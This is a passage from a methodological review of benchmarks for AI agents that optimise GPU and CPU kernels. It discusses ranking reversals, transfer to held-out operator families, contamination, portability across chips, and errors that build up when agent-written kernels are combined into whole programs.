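Claude Code came first on vLLM and last on SGLang, while TRAE with GPT-5 did the opposite. The other three agents' success rates were between 18% and 28% on vLLM and at least 80% on SGLang, so SGLang can't simply have been harder.

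The reversal rests on 15 SGLang tasks, and some of it depends on the judge. Three of Claude Code's seven fast SGLang versions failed the second condition. Claude Code still came last on speed alone, with seven successes against twelve or thirteen for the others. The reversal between Claude Code and TRAE with GPT-5 is reasonably secure. By a rough exact test, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time on vLLM and 0.3% of the time on SGLang, or 5% on SGLang by speed alone. However, this pair is the most extreme of six, so these percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Claude Code's lead on vLLM over TRAE with the same model, 18 to 11, could easily be due to chance.

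Nangia and colleagues link the reversal to the agents keeping the same approaches across codebases. According to the judge, Claude Code tended to find partial or alternative solutions on both codebases, while the other agents more often arrived at the human engineer's solution. The researchers argue that the first approach worked better on vLLM and the second on SGLang.

The evidence for this is thin. On vLLM, TRAE with GPT-5 matched the human approach more often than any other agent but succeeded least often. The agents never saw the human solution, so they could not have chosen to match it. SGLang's tasks may have had more obvious fixes. The same judge decided whether an agent had changed the right code and whether its approach resembled the human one, and a version that resembles the human one is more likely to pass both checks. Nobody had compared the judge's verdicts with those of human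 reviewers.

The comparison between Claude Code and TRAE with Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more informative because both use the same model. If SGLang's fixes had been in that model's training data, both agents should have benefited, yet one succeeded on four tasks and the other on twelve. The scaffold probably explains the difference, but the study can't show which part of it was responsible. The agents are also at least a year old, so their success rates matter less than the change in their ranking. The two codebases count as only two families, so the result is weak evidence about a third serving program.

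### Whether models find the same kernels hard

If two models struggle with the same kernels, one model's results help predict the other's. Budanaz and colleagues tested this with three open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B, Kimi-K2.7 and OSS-120B. Within each part of their benchmark, they calculated the rank correlation between two models' per-kernel speedups.

| Part of the benchmark | Rank correlation between pairs of models |
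|---|---|
| Short loops, in C and Fortran | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Scientific codes | 0.58 to 0.71 |
| Machine-learning tasks, on one GPU | 0.10 to 0.71 |

The models largely get their better and worse results on the same loop kernels. On machine-learning tasks, one model may greatly speed up a kernel that another fails on. The lowest correlations between models are uncertain because there were at most 20 machine-learning tasks, and one comparison between two models used only nine. With nine tasks, a measured correlation of 0.10 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.7.

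These correlations compare models within one kind of task, so they don't show whether a model that is good at loops is also good at machine-learning code. The speed ratios between models are better evidence. On loops in C, Qwen3.8-27B's programs were 1.26 times as fast as OSS-120B's. On the machine-learning tasks they were 7.3 times as fast, and faster on all nine tasks that both models solved. Kimi-K2.7's programs were about as fast as Qwen3.8-27B's on both kinds of task. A developer who used the loop results to choose between Qwen3.8-27B and OSS-120B would have picked the better model for machine learning too, but would have greatly underestimated its advantage there.

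Part of that change comes from the hardware and the language. When the models wrote GPU code instead of C for the same loops, Qwen3.8-27B's lead over OSS-120B was 2.58 times as large. Comparisons between families often change several such factors at once.

### Correctness by category

*KernelBenchX* (May 2026) compares success rates across its 15 task categories. The researchers ran five methods on every task and checked each kernel on ordinary inputs and on inputs with a few extreme values. One method solved no tasks. The table gives the other four methods' success rates in six of the categories.

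| Category | Tasks | Claude, one attempt | KernelAgent | GEAK | AutoTriton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 36 | 50% | 44% | 36% | 31% |
| Activation | 10 | 40% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Linear algebra | 17 | 18% | 6% | 35% | 6% |
| Matrix multiplication | 10 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Fusion | 60 | 10% | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| Quantisation | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All 15 categories | 176 | 23% | 11% | 31% | 17% |

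KernelAgent and GEAK both refine their code over several rounds, and both used the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat. They were effectively tied on the Math tasks, where KernelAgent solved 16 and GEAK 13. On the Fusion tasks, which combine several operations in one kernel, GEAK solved 14 of 60 and KernelAgent none. Chance can't explain KernelAgent's zero, but the Math scores are too close for this to be a clear reversal in ranking. KernelAgent may have failed on the Fusion tasks because the researchers had switched off its Fuser component, which they judged irrelevant to single-operator tasks.

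The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Fusion tasks make up a third of the benchmark. On the Math tasks alone, Claude ranks first, KernelAgent second and GEAK third, whereas on the full benchmark GEAK ranks first and KernelAgent fourth.

One failed kernel shows why fused tasks are hard. GEAK had to write a kernel that takes the exponential of every number in a list and averages the results. Its kernel filled the unused positions in the last block with zeros, the usual way to pad a sum, but did so before taking exponentials. Because the exponential of 0 is 1, each unused position added 1 to the total. The error depends on shape, since a list that fills its last block exactly needs no padding.

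The researchers calculate that category explains 9.4% of the variation in correctness and the choice of method 3.3%, and conclude that the structure of a task matters more than the method. The comparison is biased towards category, because grouping results by 15 categories explains more variation by chance than grouping them by four methods. Both percentages are also small. Most of the variation lies between tasks in the same category, so knowing a task's category helps little in predicting whether an agent will solve it. Several categories have only two to six tasks, too few for a reliable success rate.

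### Unequal familiarity and shared weaknesses

An agent may do better on one operator family because it has seen that kind of task more often, so even a genuine reversal doesn't prove that it has overfitted to that family. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from outside code optimisation, in which language models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings agreed much better after each model was adapted to each task. Much of the original disagreement therefore reflected the models' initial familiarity with the tasks.

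Nobody has made the same check for code optimisation, and developers rarely publish what their models trained on. A repository's popularity is a rough substitute for that information, because models have probably seen more of the code that many people use. *FormulaCode* (2026) groups its optimisation tasks by the repository's number of GitHub stars. Agents did poorly in the least popular fifth of repositories, as expected if familiarity helps, but they did worst in the second most popular fifth. Popular projects may have fewer easy improvements left, so popularity may affect difficulty as well as familiarity.

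The way a task is presented can also affect results. Budanaz and colleagues gave agents the same 27 scientific kernels either in a plain prompt or as a software repository with a complaint about slow code. Kimi-K2.7's programs from the repository version ran at 0.78 times the speed of those from the plain prompt. Across all three models the ratio was 0.94, which is within the noise. So a model that does worse on a codebase than on isolated kernels may be reacting partly to the format.

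A stable ranking also doesn't show that agents generalise. If every developer had trained heavily on PyTorch operators, all their agents would do worse on vLLM's and might keep the same order. That would explain the drop Zang and colleagues found in 20 of 21 combinations, but the drop would fit equally well with vLLM's operators being harder to reconstruct from a short wrapper. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to control what the agents were trained on.

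## Adapting an agent on some families and testing it on others

Researchers rarely know everything a commercial model was trained on, but they can control what they add to it. They can train the model further, or leave it unchanged and give the agent a memory of past failures, a library of techniques or a policy for choosing measurements. They can keep some task families out of this adaptation and test the agent on them afterwards to find out whether it learnt anything general.

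### What a clean test needs

In an ideal design, the researchers exclude whole task families from every stage of the adaptation, including the choice between versions of the agent. They also run a control agent with the same model, tools and budget but without whatever the adaptation added. They report results for familiar and new families separately, and use only tasks that the agent has not practised, even in the familiar families.

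As in the worked split earlier, the control allows for the new families being harder. Dividing the adapted agent's speedup by the control's gives the gain from adaptation on those tasks. If the gain is A_familiar on practised families and A_new on held-out ones, the share that carries over is

$$\frac{\ln A_{\text{new}}}{\ln A_{\text{familiar}}}$$

Suppose adaptation raises the mean speedup from 1.2 to 1.8 on familiar families and from 1.0 to 1.1 on new ones. It multiplies the speedup by 1.5 and 1.1 respectively, so just under a quarter of the benefit carries over, measured on a log scale. Reporting only the adapted agent's fall from 1.8 to 1.1 would hide the unadapted control's fall from 1.2 to 1.0. A negative share would mean that adaptation reduced the speedup on new families.

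With few families, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers hold out. They can avoid this by holding out each family in turn and adapting a fresh agent each time, which gives a held-out result for every family. No published study of code-optimising agents appears to have done this. The studies below each use a single split, and most don't divide their tasks by family.

### Skills drawn from expert kernels

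*KLineage* comes closest to the ideal design. It addresses a common weakness of language models, which can name many optimisations but often apply them where they don't work. For example, loading several numbers at once requires data that is aligned in memory. To learn such conditions, a model takes a fast kernel written by an expert and removes one optimisation at a time, keeping each simpler version only if it still passes the tests. Reversed, these steps turn the simple code back into the expert's kernel. The model then writes up each step as a skill, which records what to change, where, under which conditions and with what risks. A skill enters the library only if an agent given only that skill can reproduce its effect. On an H100, 52 of 72 candidate skills passed this check.

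The skills came from five operators: matrix multiplication, convolution, full attention, a gated delta network (a recurrent form of attention) and Top-K, which picks the k largest entries in a list. The researchers then tested the library on five other operators. The coding agent Codex, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, had two hours per operator, with or without the skills. On the H100, its kernels were 1.73 times as fast with the skills as without them, by geometric mean. On Huawei's Ascend 910B, with a library built for that chip, they were 1.41 times as fast on the four operators for which the agent produced a valid kernel both with and without the skills. The 1.41 figure excludes the clearest benefit of the skills, which was on the fifth operator, sparse attention, where the agent succeeded only with them.

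The skills helped in all nine comparisons, which would happen about one time in 512 if they made no difference and the comparisons were independent. The size of the gain is less certain because, by the formula given earlier, single runs on five kernels can reliably detect only a ratio of about 2.1 or more, even with the less variable of the two models measured there.

None of the five targets contributed to the library, but most have a close relative that did. The last column counts the optimisations the researchers found in the final Ascend code.

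| Target operator | What it does | Closest source operator | Optimisations without and with skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Attends to a selected subset of tokens | Full attention | 7, 13 |
| Grouped-query attention | Shares stored data between several attention heads | Full attention | 10, 14 |
| KDA | A recurrent form of attention | Gated delta network | 7, 9 |
| Top-P | Keeps the likeliest words up to a total probability | Top-K | 8, 9 |
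| Add-RMSNorm | Adds two inputs, then rescales each row | None | 8, 10 |

Only Add-RMSNorm is clearly from a new family. The two operators related to full attention account for 10 of the 15 added optimisations, which suggests that the skills transfer best between closely related operators. However, this is only a count of the techniques present and doesn't measure how much time each one saves.

The paper also describes the control inconsistently. In the section on transfer, the control has no skills, but the introduction and an appendix describe an agent that received the expert kernels' source code. If the control had neither skills nor source code, the 1.73 measures the value of expert knowledge in any form. If it had the source code, the 1.73 measures how much better the skills convey that knowledge than the code does, which would be a more impressive result.

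The results on the source operators don't show how much of the benefit carries over. On the H100, KLineage's kernels for those five operators were about 7.5 times as fast, by geometric mean, as those of an agent given the expert code. That experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 and a budget of $10 per operator, so the drop from 7.5 to 1.73 could reflect the change of model and budget as well as the change of operators.

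A larger test used KernelBench's 100 Level 2 tasks, which are short sequences of operations. On NVIDIA hardware, the skills raised the number of tasks on which the agent beat PyTorch's compiler from 26 to 42, and the mean speedup from 1.05 to 1.32. On Ascend, the number of correct programs rose from 68 to 100, and the number faster than ordinary PyTorch rose from 22 to 93. The skills may help more on Ascend because models have seen less code for it, though the two baselines also differ. On both platforms, the tasks rely mainly on matrix products and convolutions, which are two of the library's sources, so this tests new combinations of operations.

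Building the H100 library cost $131. That is $26 for each of the five target operators, but it would be $1.31 per task if the library were used for 100 tasks. The same money could have paid for longer searches in the control, so a fair budget depends on how many tasks will use the library.

### Training on 6,000 composed tasks

Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, trained ByteDance's language model Seed1.6 by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make it more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. A wrong kernel earned −1 and a correct one earned 1. The reward rose to 2 if the kernel took at least 5% less time than ordinary PyTorch, and to 3 if it also beat PyTorch's compiler by that margin.

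The training tasks form a dataset called CUDA-Agent-Ops-6K. Dai and colleagues collected operators from PyTorch and from Transformers, a library of language models. They had a language model chain up to five PyTorch operators into one task. About 84% of the 6,000 tasks contain exactly two operators. The team kept only tasks that ran without error, gave repeatable results, produced different outputs for different inputs and took between 1 and 100 milliseconds.

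To keep test tasks out of the training set, they compared programs by their syntax trees, which represent the nested structure of code, and removed every training task whose similarity to any KernelBench program exceeded 0.9. They then tested the model on all 250 KernelBench tasks, using Seed1.6 without this training in the same agent loop as a control.

| KernelBench level | Faster than PyTorch's compiler, before and after training | Geometric mean speedup over the compiler, before and after |
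|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (single operations) | 51%, 97% | 1.25, 1.87 |
| Level 2 (short sequences) | 16%, 100% | 0.50, 2.80 |
| Level 3 (whole networks) | 2%, 90% | 0.40, 1.52 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher success rates of 100%, 100% and 92%. Both sets of figures show that training greatly improved the agent, and the control rules out easy tasks as the explanation. The Level 3 result is particularly good evidence that the agent can handle longer programs, because Level 3 tasks are whole networks, which are much larger than most of the training tasks.

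A test set filtered by similarity gives much weaker evidence about new families. A similarity limit of 0.9 removes near-copies, but the remaining tasks can still be new combinations of familiar operations, as they were in the test that Baronio and colleagues built. If Level 2 tasks are grouped by their slowest operation, nearly all of them belong to families that the agent practised on.

The agent's instructions increase this overlap. They allow it to call NVIDIA's library for matrix products and require it to do so for convolutions, so the heaviest step is often the same library call in training and testing. Much of what the agent learns is how to combine the smaller operations around that call. In one of the paper's examples, the agent also switched on TF32, a faster number format. The speedup would probably be smaller against the *KernelBench-Verified* baseline, which also uses TF32.

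### A policy for choosing measurements

In *Less Is More*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same 6,000 tasks to adapt an agent without training its model. Their system, AutoProfiler, learns which hardware measurements to take before a language model rewrites a kernel. More measurements don't always help. In one test, the mean speedup was 1.37 with four and 1.26 with six.

AutoProfiler's policy is a decision tree. It first measures how busy the chip's arithmetic units and memory are, and the results determine what else it measures. While the tree is being built, a language model proposes extra measurements or new branches. AutoProfiler accepts a proposal only if it improves the average result on the training kernels by a set margin. The finished tree has 58 end points and stays fixed during testing.

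On KernelBench, AutoProfiler had a geometric mean speedup of 1.704, against 1.570 for CudaForge, the best of four competing systems. All used GPT-5.6 Sol for a single optimisation pass. Each average covers only the tasks that system solved, which were 87.2% for AutoProfiler and 78.4% for CudaForge. The four competitors also differ from AutoProfiler in more than their choice of measurements, so none of them is an unadapted control.

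A smaller experiment on 48 kernels isolates the policy by changing only the measurements.

| Measurements given to the model | Geometric mean speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 1.197 |
| A randomly chosen set | 1.215 |
| The best single set for all kernels | 1.314 |
| The set chosen by the tree | 1.379 |
| The best set for each kernel, chosen after testing | 1.573 |

The tree's kernels were 15% faster than those written without measurements, but only 5% faster than those written with one well-chosen set of measurements. That is about a quarter of the apparent room for improvement. The last row probably overstates that room, because picking the fastest of several results also favours lucky ones.

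Wang and colleagues call KernelBench out-of-distribution, meaning that its tasks differ in kind from the training tasks. The label fits the individual programs, since the tree was built without them. But KernelBench and the training set both consist largely of common PyTorch operators, and Dai and colleagues' filter removed only the closest matches, so the label is too strong if readers take it to mean that the task families are new.

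New operators may affect this policy less than they would a trained model, because the tree never uses an operator's name. A softmax and a row sum that are both limited by memory can produce similar measurements, which leads the policy to treat them similarly. This is a good reason to expect the policy to transfer, but it also means that a test on new operators may only give the policy measurements like those it was trained on. A harder test would use kernels whose measurements fall outside the training range.

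The results by level don't suggest that the policy needs test tasks that closely match its training tasks. On Level 2, which most resembles the training tasks, AutoProfiler was slightly behind CudaForge (1.775 against 1.808), but it was ahead on Level 3 (1.352 against 1.099). KernelBench had some influence on the project, though. In a preliminary study, Wang and colleagues compared four sets of measurements on 128 of its kernels. The sets covered memory, latency, computation and algorithm, which are also the four branches at the root of the tree.

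### Rules learnt from failures

*AdaExplore* (Du, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a memory of its mistakes. GPT-5-mini attempted 200 synthetic Triton tasks, modelled on KernelBench's Level 1, and turned its failures into short rules. The team merged duplicates and discarded rules that came up fewer than three times, which left 78. The most common rule is that a particular Triton number type can't be called as a function. The tests used KernelBench's Levels 2 and 3.

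On Level 2, the memory raised the share of tasks solved in one attempt from 22% to 54%. A reference list of Triton functions of about the same length raised it only to 34%, so the longer prompt alone does not explain the gain. Most of the rules concern the language and its surrounding code, which are the same for a softmax and a convolution. The rules should therefore work for new families too, but the experiment did not hold out any families to test this.

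The memory's effect on speed is less consistent. On TritonBench-T, a separate set of 166 tasks, the memory raised single-attempt correctness from 54% to 82%, but the share of programs at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline stayed at 7%. In the full system, which makes 50 attempts per task, removing the memory lowered the mean speedup on Level 2 from 2.63 to 2.23, although correctness was nearly perfect either way. The rules probably prevented wasted attempts, which left more of the search for finding faster code.

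The memory sometimes lowered performance on whole networks. When the agent repeatedly revised one program, adding the rules reduced the mean speedup on Level 3 from 1.29 to 1.16, though it raised the mean speedup on Level 2 from 1.96 to 2.59. Du and colleagues suggest that the rules encourage cautious edits, whereas networks need larger changes.

The 50-attempt comparison is also not quite equal in total attempts. Building the memory took up to 25 attempts on each of 200 tasks, or up to 5,000 in total, as many as the whole Level 2 test. A control given those extra attempts for longer searches might narrow the gap. As with KLineage's library, the number of building attempts per task falls as more tasks use the same memory.

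*SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also has an agent write skills, but leaves reusing them across tasks to future work. The agent writes a skill for one task at a time, and new copies of the agent then use the skill on that task. Across three KernelBench networks, the mean speedup rose from 1.16 to 1.51, mostly because of one recurrent network. This shows that practice on a task helps with the same task.

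### Training sets that could support a family-level test

Two further studies trained small models on large collections of kernel tasks, but neither split the tasks by family. In *DRTriton*, Guo, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100,000 synthetic programs generated from 61 operators, including those in KernelBench. The finished system beat PyTorch on 92% of KernelBench Level 2 tasks, while GPT-5.2 did so on 23%.

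The system also wrote correct code for 99% of synthetic programs containing 20 operators. When a program is complex, the system can search for a way to split it into several smaller kernels, so a long program need not be much harder than its parts. Like the KernelBench tasks, the synthetic programs contain only operators from the training list.

The same generator would make it easy to leave out one family at a time. The researchers could delete, say, every normalisation operator from the list, train a new model and test it on normalisation. They would also have to remove the same operators from the 2,026 worked examples that the model is trained on before reinforcement learning. Generating another 100,000 programs takes about an hour and a half on a 32-core machine, by Guo and colleagues' figures, so most of the compute would go into repeating the training.

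In *AMDKernelVault*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on kernels for AMD chips. After training, it wrote correct HIP code in one attempt for 34.0% of 200 KernelBench tasks, up from 14.5% before and compared with 24.0% for GPT-5. They excluded test tasks from training by source and task identifier, but acknowledge that the training data may still contain programs with the same function as a test task but different code. They leave success rates by operator family to future work.

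### Contamination

These studies can show which tasks the researchers left out of the adaptation. The underlying model may still have been trained on those tasks, a problem called contamination, because its training data included public text and code that can contain the benchmark. KernelBench has been public since early 2025, and so have many solutions to it. One of Liu, Huang and colleagues' sources is a public archive of kernels that another AI system wrote for KernelBench tasks, with test results and timings. A model trained on that archive could have learned from solutions to the test tasks.

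Contamination can also pass from one model to another. Dai and colleagues point out that Kevin, the model described earlier, was trained on part of KernelBench, and that another team then trained a different model on Kevin's output. The second model can be contaminated by the benchmark even if its own training set contains none of the original tasks. Dai and colleagues also criticise CUDA-L1, which was trained and tested on the same KernelBench tasks.

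A task family can be called unseen only relative to a known set of data. It may be missing from an agent's memory but present in the model's original training data. Careful researchers would report whether they checked the memory, the training data or both.

Comparing the adapted agent with an unadapted control partly protects against memorisation. If the underlying model has memorised a solution, both agents can use it, which inflates both scores but doesn't by itself create a difference between them. The gain over the control is therefore more trustworthy than either score, though memorisation can still distort it. If the control already reproduces a fast kernel from memory, adaptation has little room to improve on it. A skill that names the right technique might also help the adapted agent recall a published solution instead of working one out.

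### Filters, new operators and private tasks

Similarity filters are the easiest remedy, but they work only on data that the researchers can inspect. Like the text filters described earlier, filters based on syntax trees can miss programs that compute the same thing in different code. Lowering the similarity limit would remove more close relatives of the test tasks, but it would also discard useful training tasks. Researchers could instead keep the limit and report the gain separately for test tasks with and without a close relative in the training set. If only the tasks with a close relative showed a gain, it would probably depend on familiarity.

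Another remedy is to test on operators from outside the usual benchmarks. *FastKernels* takes about 130 targets from production systems and compares agents' kernels with those human experts wrote for the same systems. It tests Dr. Kernel, a model trained by reinforcement learning, and reports that other agents developed around KernelBench did not reproduce their published results in its setting. Those agents may have adapted to KernelBench, but a change of interface or hardware could also cause such failures.

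Tests on new operators must also check that the agent wrote the kernel itself. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, much of the apparent success came from programs that fell back on PyTorch. The same project's agent has access to 298 files of reference kernels. A transfer test of such an agent would have to remove any reference kernels for the test operators.

Production operators are often public, so a model may have seen them in training even if they are new to a benchmark. Operators invented after the model's training cutoff are safer tests, although many, like KDA, modify older ones.

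Private tasks prevent the most direct leak, because unpublished code can't enter a public training set. However, outsiders can't check the tasks for errors, and testing a commercial model usually means sending the tasks to its developer's servers. Test organisers therefore need replacement tasks and agreements on how the developer may use the data. As with secret seeds, they can publish each set of tasks once they stop using it.

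## Moving optimised code to other machines and into whole programs

A kernel can also fail on the same input when it runs on another chip or in a larger program where it has to work with other kernels.

### Why speed is less portable than correctness

A programming language's definition specifies what a program computes but not how long it takes. Ordinary C code therefore gives the same results on any machine with a sound compiler, apart from small rounding differences. Its speed depends on the chip, though, and an agent usually tunes its code by timing it on only one.

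Code optimised for one machine can run slower on another, partly because cache sizes differ. Suppose a kernel multiplies matrices in blocks of 256 × 256 four-byte numbers. Each block takes 256 kilobytes, so two input blocks and one output block fit in a one-megabyte cache. On a chip with half that cache, the kernel has to keep fetching data from slower memory.

Machines also differ in the instructions they offer. *KERNELSHIFT* (Huang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arm has extended its processors over time. Neon instructions process a fixed number of values at once, while the later SVE and SVE2 instructions adapt to each chip's vector width. SME2 adds matrix tiles. One tile instruction multiplies every number in one list by every number in another and adds the products to a grid. Two lists of 16 numbers therefore give 256 products, while a vector instruction on the same lists gives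 16. Older code still runs on a chip with matrix tiles but doesn't use them, and using them often means reorganising the whole kernel.

Code that names such instructions directly won't compile for a chip without them, so it is an exception to the rule that correctness carries over.

Re-running finished code on a new machine therefore tests only the program. Code full of instructions specific to one chip will fail completely when re-run on another, but the agent that wrote it might still produce excellent code if asked to optimise again for the new chip.

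### Re-running finished code on another chip

Budanaz and colleagues re-ran their agents' final programs for the short loop kernels on NVIDIA's GH200, which pairs an H100 GPU with a 72-core Arm processor. The agents had worked on AMD's MI300A, which combines a processor and a GPU. The researchers skipped any program with device-specific code, and the fourth column below counts those programs as failures.

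| Language | Skipped | Correct on the GH200, of the rest | Correct, of all programs | Rank correlation of speedups | Mean speedup on the GH200 ÷ on the MI300A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 29% | 99% | 70% | 0.96 | 1.61 |
| Fortran | 0% | 93% | 93% | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| HIP | 25% | 95% | 71% | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| Triton | 4% | 98% | 94% | 0.95 | 1.09 |

Budanaz and colleagues conclude that the optimisations transfer, since 93% to 99% of programs without device-specific code were still correct. The fourth column is more relevant to someone who has to move a whole collection of kernels. About three in ten of the C and HIP programs would need rewriting. The skipped programs may also have been the ones most closely tuned to the first machine, in which case the results for the rest overstate portability.

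The rank correlations show that kernels with larger speedups on one machine tended to have larger speedups on the other. This pattern would also appear if the baseline were slow on the same kernels on both machines. In C, the mean speedup rose because the agents' programs used the 72 processor cores better than the baseline did, so the rise doesn't show that the code suits the new chip. A better test would have agents optimise the same kernels on the GH200 and compare those programs with the transferred ones.

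### Optimising again on other makers' chips

Zang and colleagues had agents write kernels for the 110 PyTorch operators in their benchmark, starting from scratch on each of six platforms: NVIDIA, Moore Threads, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX and two that they keep anonymous. All the kernels were in Triton, which has a compiler for each platform. The table gives the share of operators solved and, after the slash, the mean speedup over that platform's own PyTorch operators.

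| Platform | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code, Qwen3.5-27b | Claude Code, MiniMax M-2.5 | AutoKernel, GLM-5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 92% / 0.86 | 80% / 0.68 | 69% / 0.78 | 87% / 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% / 0.80 | 75% / 0.61 | 74% / 0.59 | 56% / 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% / 0.87 | 75% / 0.85 | 73% / 0.72 | 64% / 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% / 0.83 | 23% / 0.81 | 69% / 0.58 | 25% / 1.01 |
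| Platform A | 89% / 0.18 | 78% / 0.25 | 69% / 0.16 | 53% / 0.82 |
| Platform B | 96% / 0.89 | 82% / 0.77 | 83% / 0.63 | 59% / 1.00 |

On Platform A, agents still wrote correct kernels, but most were very slow. Thirteen of the 15 combinations of model and method had mean speedups below 0.4. A weak compiler could explain this, because it would slow every agent's code. AutoKernel's mean speedup of 0.82 suggests that fast Triton code is possible there for some operators, but AutoKernel solved only about half of the operators, and those may have been the easy ones.

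On Iluvatar CoreX, correctness fell instead, and only for some agents. AutoKernel with GLM-5.0 solved about 68 fewer operators there than on NVIDIA. Zang and colleagues traced failures on at least ten operators to features that the platform's software doesn't support, and they also saw the compiler hang and crash. Those faults alone can't explain the results, because Claude Code with MiniMax solved 69% of the operators on both platforms. The three agents that used MiniMax all beat the four that used GLM-5.0 or Qwen on Iluvatar CoreX, although none of them beat any of those four on NVIDIA.

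Across all 15 combinations, the rank correlation in correctness between NVIDIA and Iluvatar CoreX is 0.66, compared with 0.84 to 0.89 between NVIDIA and the other four platforms. Among the nine agents alone, the correlation between NVIDIA and Iluvatar CoreX is only about 0.3, calculated from the published percentages. A developer choosing an agent for Iluvatar CoreX would therefore learn little from NVIDIA results. Most of these results come from single runs, but a fall from 87% to 25% is far too large to be due to chance.

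Succeeding on a new platform also took more work. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 used 84 million tokens and 9 hours for the 110 operators on NVIDIA. On the other platforms it used between 1.27 and 2.06 times as many tokens and up to twice the time.

### New instructions for familiar processors

Huang and colleagues used KernelShift (November 2026), a benchmark of 99 kernels from open-source libraries, to study what happens when a processor gains new instructions. Agents have 40 tool calls to compile, test or inspect their code, and never see the dimensions of the test inputs. The score is the kernel's speed relative to an expert's kernel for the same chip. With Arm's SVE instructions, the best agents beat the experts on three of the four libraries, with kernels running up to 2.74 times as fast, but reached only 0.70 of the speed of KleidiAI, Arm's hand-tuned library.

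Moving from SVE to SVE2 made little difference to the models' scores. On eight kernels whose expert versions need the newer instructions, each model's SVE2 score was 0.94 to 1.05 times its SVE score. Moving to SME2, tested on six KleidiAI kernels with three runs each, was harder for some models.

| Model | Relative speed with SVE | Relative speed with SME2 | Final SME2 kernels that use matrix tiles |
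|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 15 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 5 of 18 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 5 of 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.21 | 0.09 | 1 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.18 | 0.07 | Not given |

GLM-5.3 had the highest score with SVE but lost more than half of it. On one matrix product, Opus used the tiles and reached 94% of the expert's speed, while Sonnet and DeepSeek used older vector methods and reached 6% and 5%. Tile use doesn't fully explain the scores, because Sonnet and GLM used tiles equally often but only GLM's score fell.

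These scores depend on the experts as well as the agents. If Arm's engineers gained more from SME2 than from SVE, an agent could write faster code with SME2 and still score lower. The standard deviations for Opus and GLM with SME2 were about 0.2, so Opus's apparent rise could be due to chance.

A second experiment avoids the problem of changing experts by scoring all the results against the same expert code. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-luna optimise 20 kernels on an Apple M4 under three sets of permitted instructions. Its speed relative to the expert code was 0.141 with Neon alone, 0.059 when SME2's vector instructions were also allowed, and 0.085 when the matrix tiles were allowed as well, although none of its final kernels used the tiles. The agent could have written the same Neon kernels every time, so the extra options made its choices worse.

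Arm's documentation raised the score on these kernels from 0.083 to 0.130, but unexpectedly it did so without teaching the agent to use the new SME2 hardware. Instead, 14 of the 20 best kernels used Neon, up from seven, and none used SME2's vector instructions. A list of common SME2 mistakes, with examples, raised the score to 0.167, although five kernels became slower.

### From a fast kernel to a faster program

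A faster kernel speeds up only its own share of a program's running time. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program's speedup is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

A kernel that takes 30% of the time and becomes five times as fast makes the program only 1.32 times as fast.

Huang and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite 18 matrix-multiplication kernels for two small language models that run on Arm processors. Timed alone, the new kernels were on average 1.5 times as fast as those in the serving program llama.cpp. When they were used inside llama.cpp, prompt processing was 1.30 to 1.57 times as fast and text generation was 1.04 to 1.10 times as fast. The models' ability to predict text did not change. The kernels are specialised to the two models' shapes, which is legitimate here because those shapes are fixed.

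That experiment replaced one kind of kernel in two models. *FastKernels* goes further and has an agent write most of a model's components. Its 384 tasks form four levels: single operations, fused operations, whole layers or blocks, and complete models. Each larger task calls the smaller ones, as in production software, so the researchers can switch on the agent-written parts together.

The researchers ran five agents: Claude Code, Codex, the trained model Dr. Kernel, and two scaffolds called KDA and AKO that run a Claude model. Each agent first optimised every component separately, with production code for the parts that component called. An optimised component counted as a winner if it was correct and at least as fast as the production version. The researchers then activated each agent's winners together.

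Of the 71 winning layers and blocks, 26 (37%) failed the correctness check when the parts they called were also agent-written. Among fused operations, 29 of the 246 winners (12%) failed, according to the published counts. Thirteen of Codex's 18 winning layers and blocks failed, compared with three of AKO's 17.

Some modules remained correct but lost speed. In an extreme case, the speedup of one of Claude Code's modules, the backbone of an image-recognition model, fell from 30.3× to 7.2×. Among layers and blocks that stayed correct, the average loss was 12% for KDA and 14% for AKO, while Claude Code's average barely changed.

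### How small faults add up

*FastKernels* tests each kernel in isolation and allows an error of about 1% for 16-bit numbers. Suppose a block passes its data through ten kernels, and each makes the values 1% too large. Every kernel passes its own test, but the block's output is about 10% too large. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel and the total is about 3%, which is still over the limit. Most kernels have errors far below the limit, but a block may contain one whose error is close to it.

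The check also ignores the worst 1% of the numbers in an output, so about 40 numbers in a row of 4,096 could be badly wrong and the output would still pass. If the next kernel adds up the row or multiplies it by a matrix, those errors spread to the results it computes from the whole row.

Hidden assumptions about memory layout can do more damage. Production code may return a matrix stored row by row, column by column, or as part of a larger matrix with gaps between the rows, together with a record of the spacing. An agent might write a kernel that doesn't use this record and works only if the rows follow one another directly. The kernel would then read the wrong numbers once another component returned its output in a different layout. *FastKernels* catches many such faults by reproducing the layouts recorded from production runs, but a new agent-written component can return a layout that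 never occurred in those runs.

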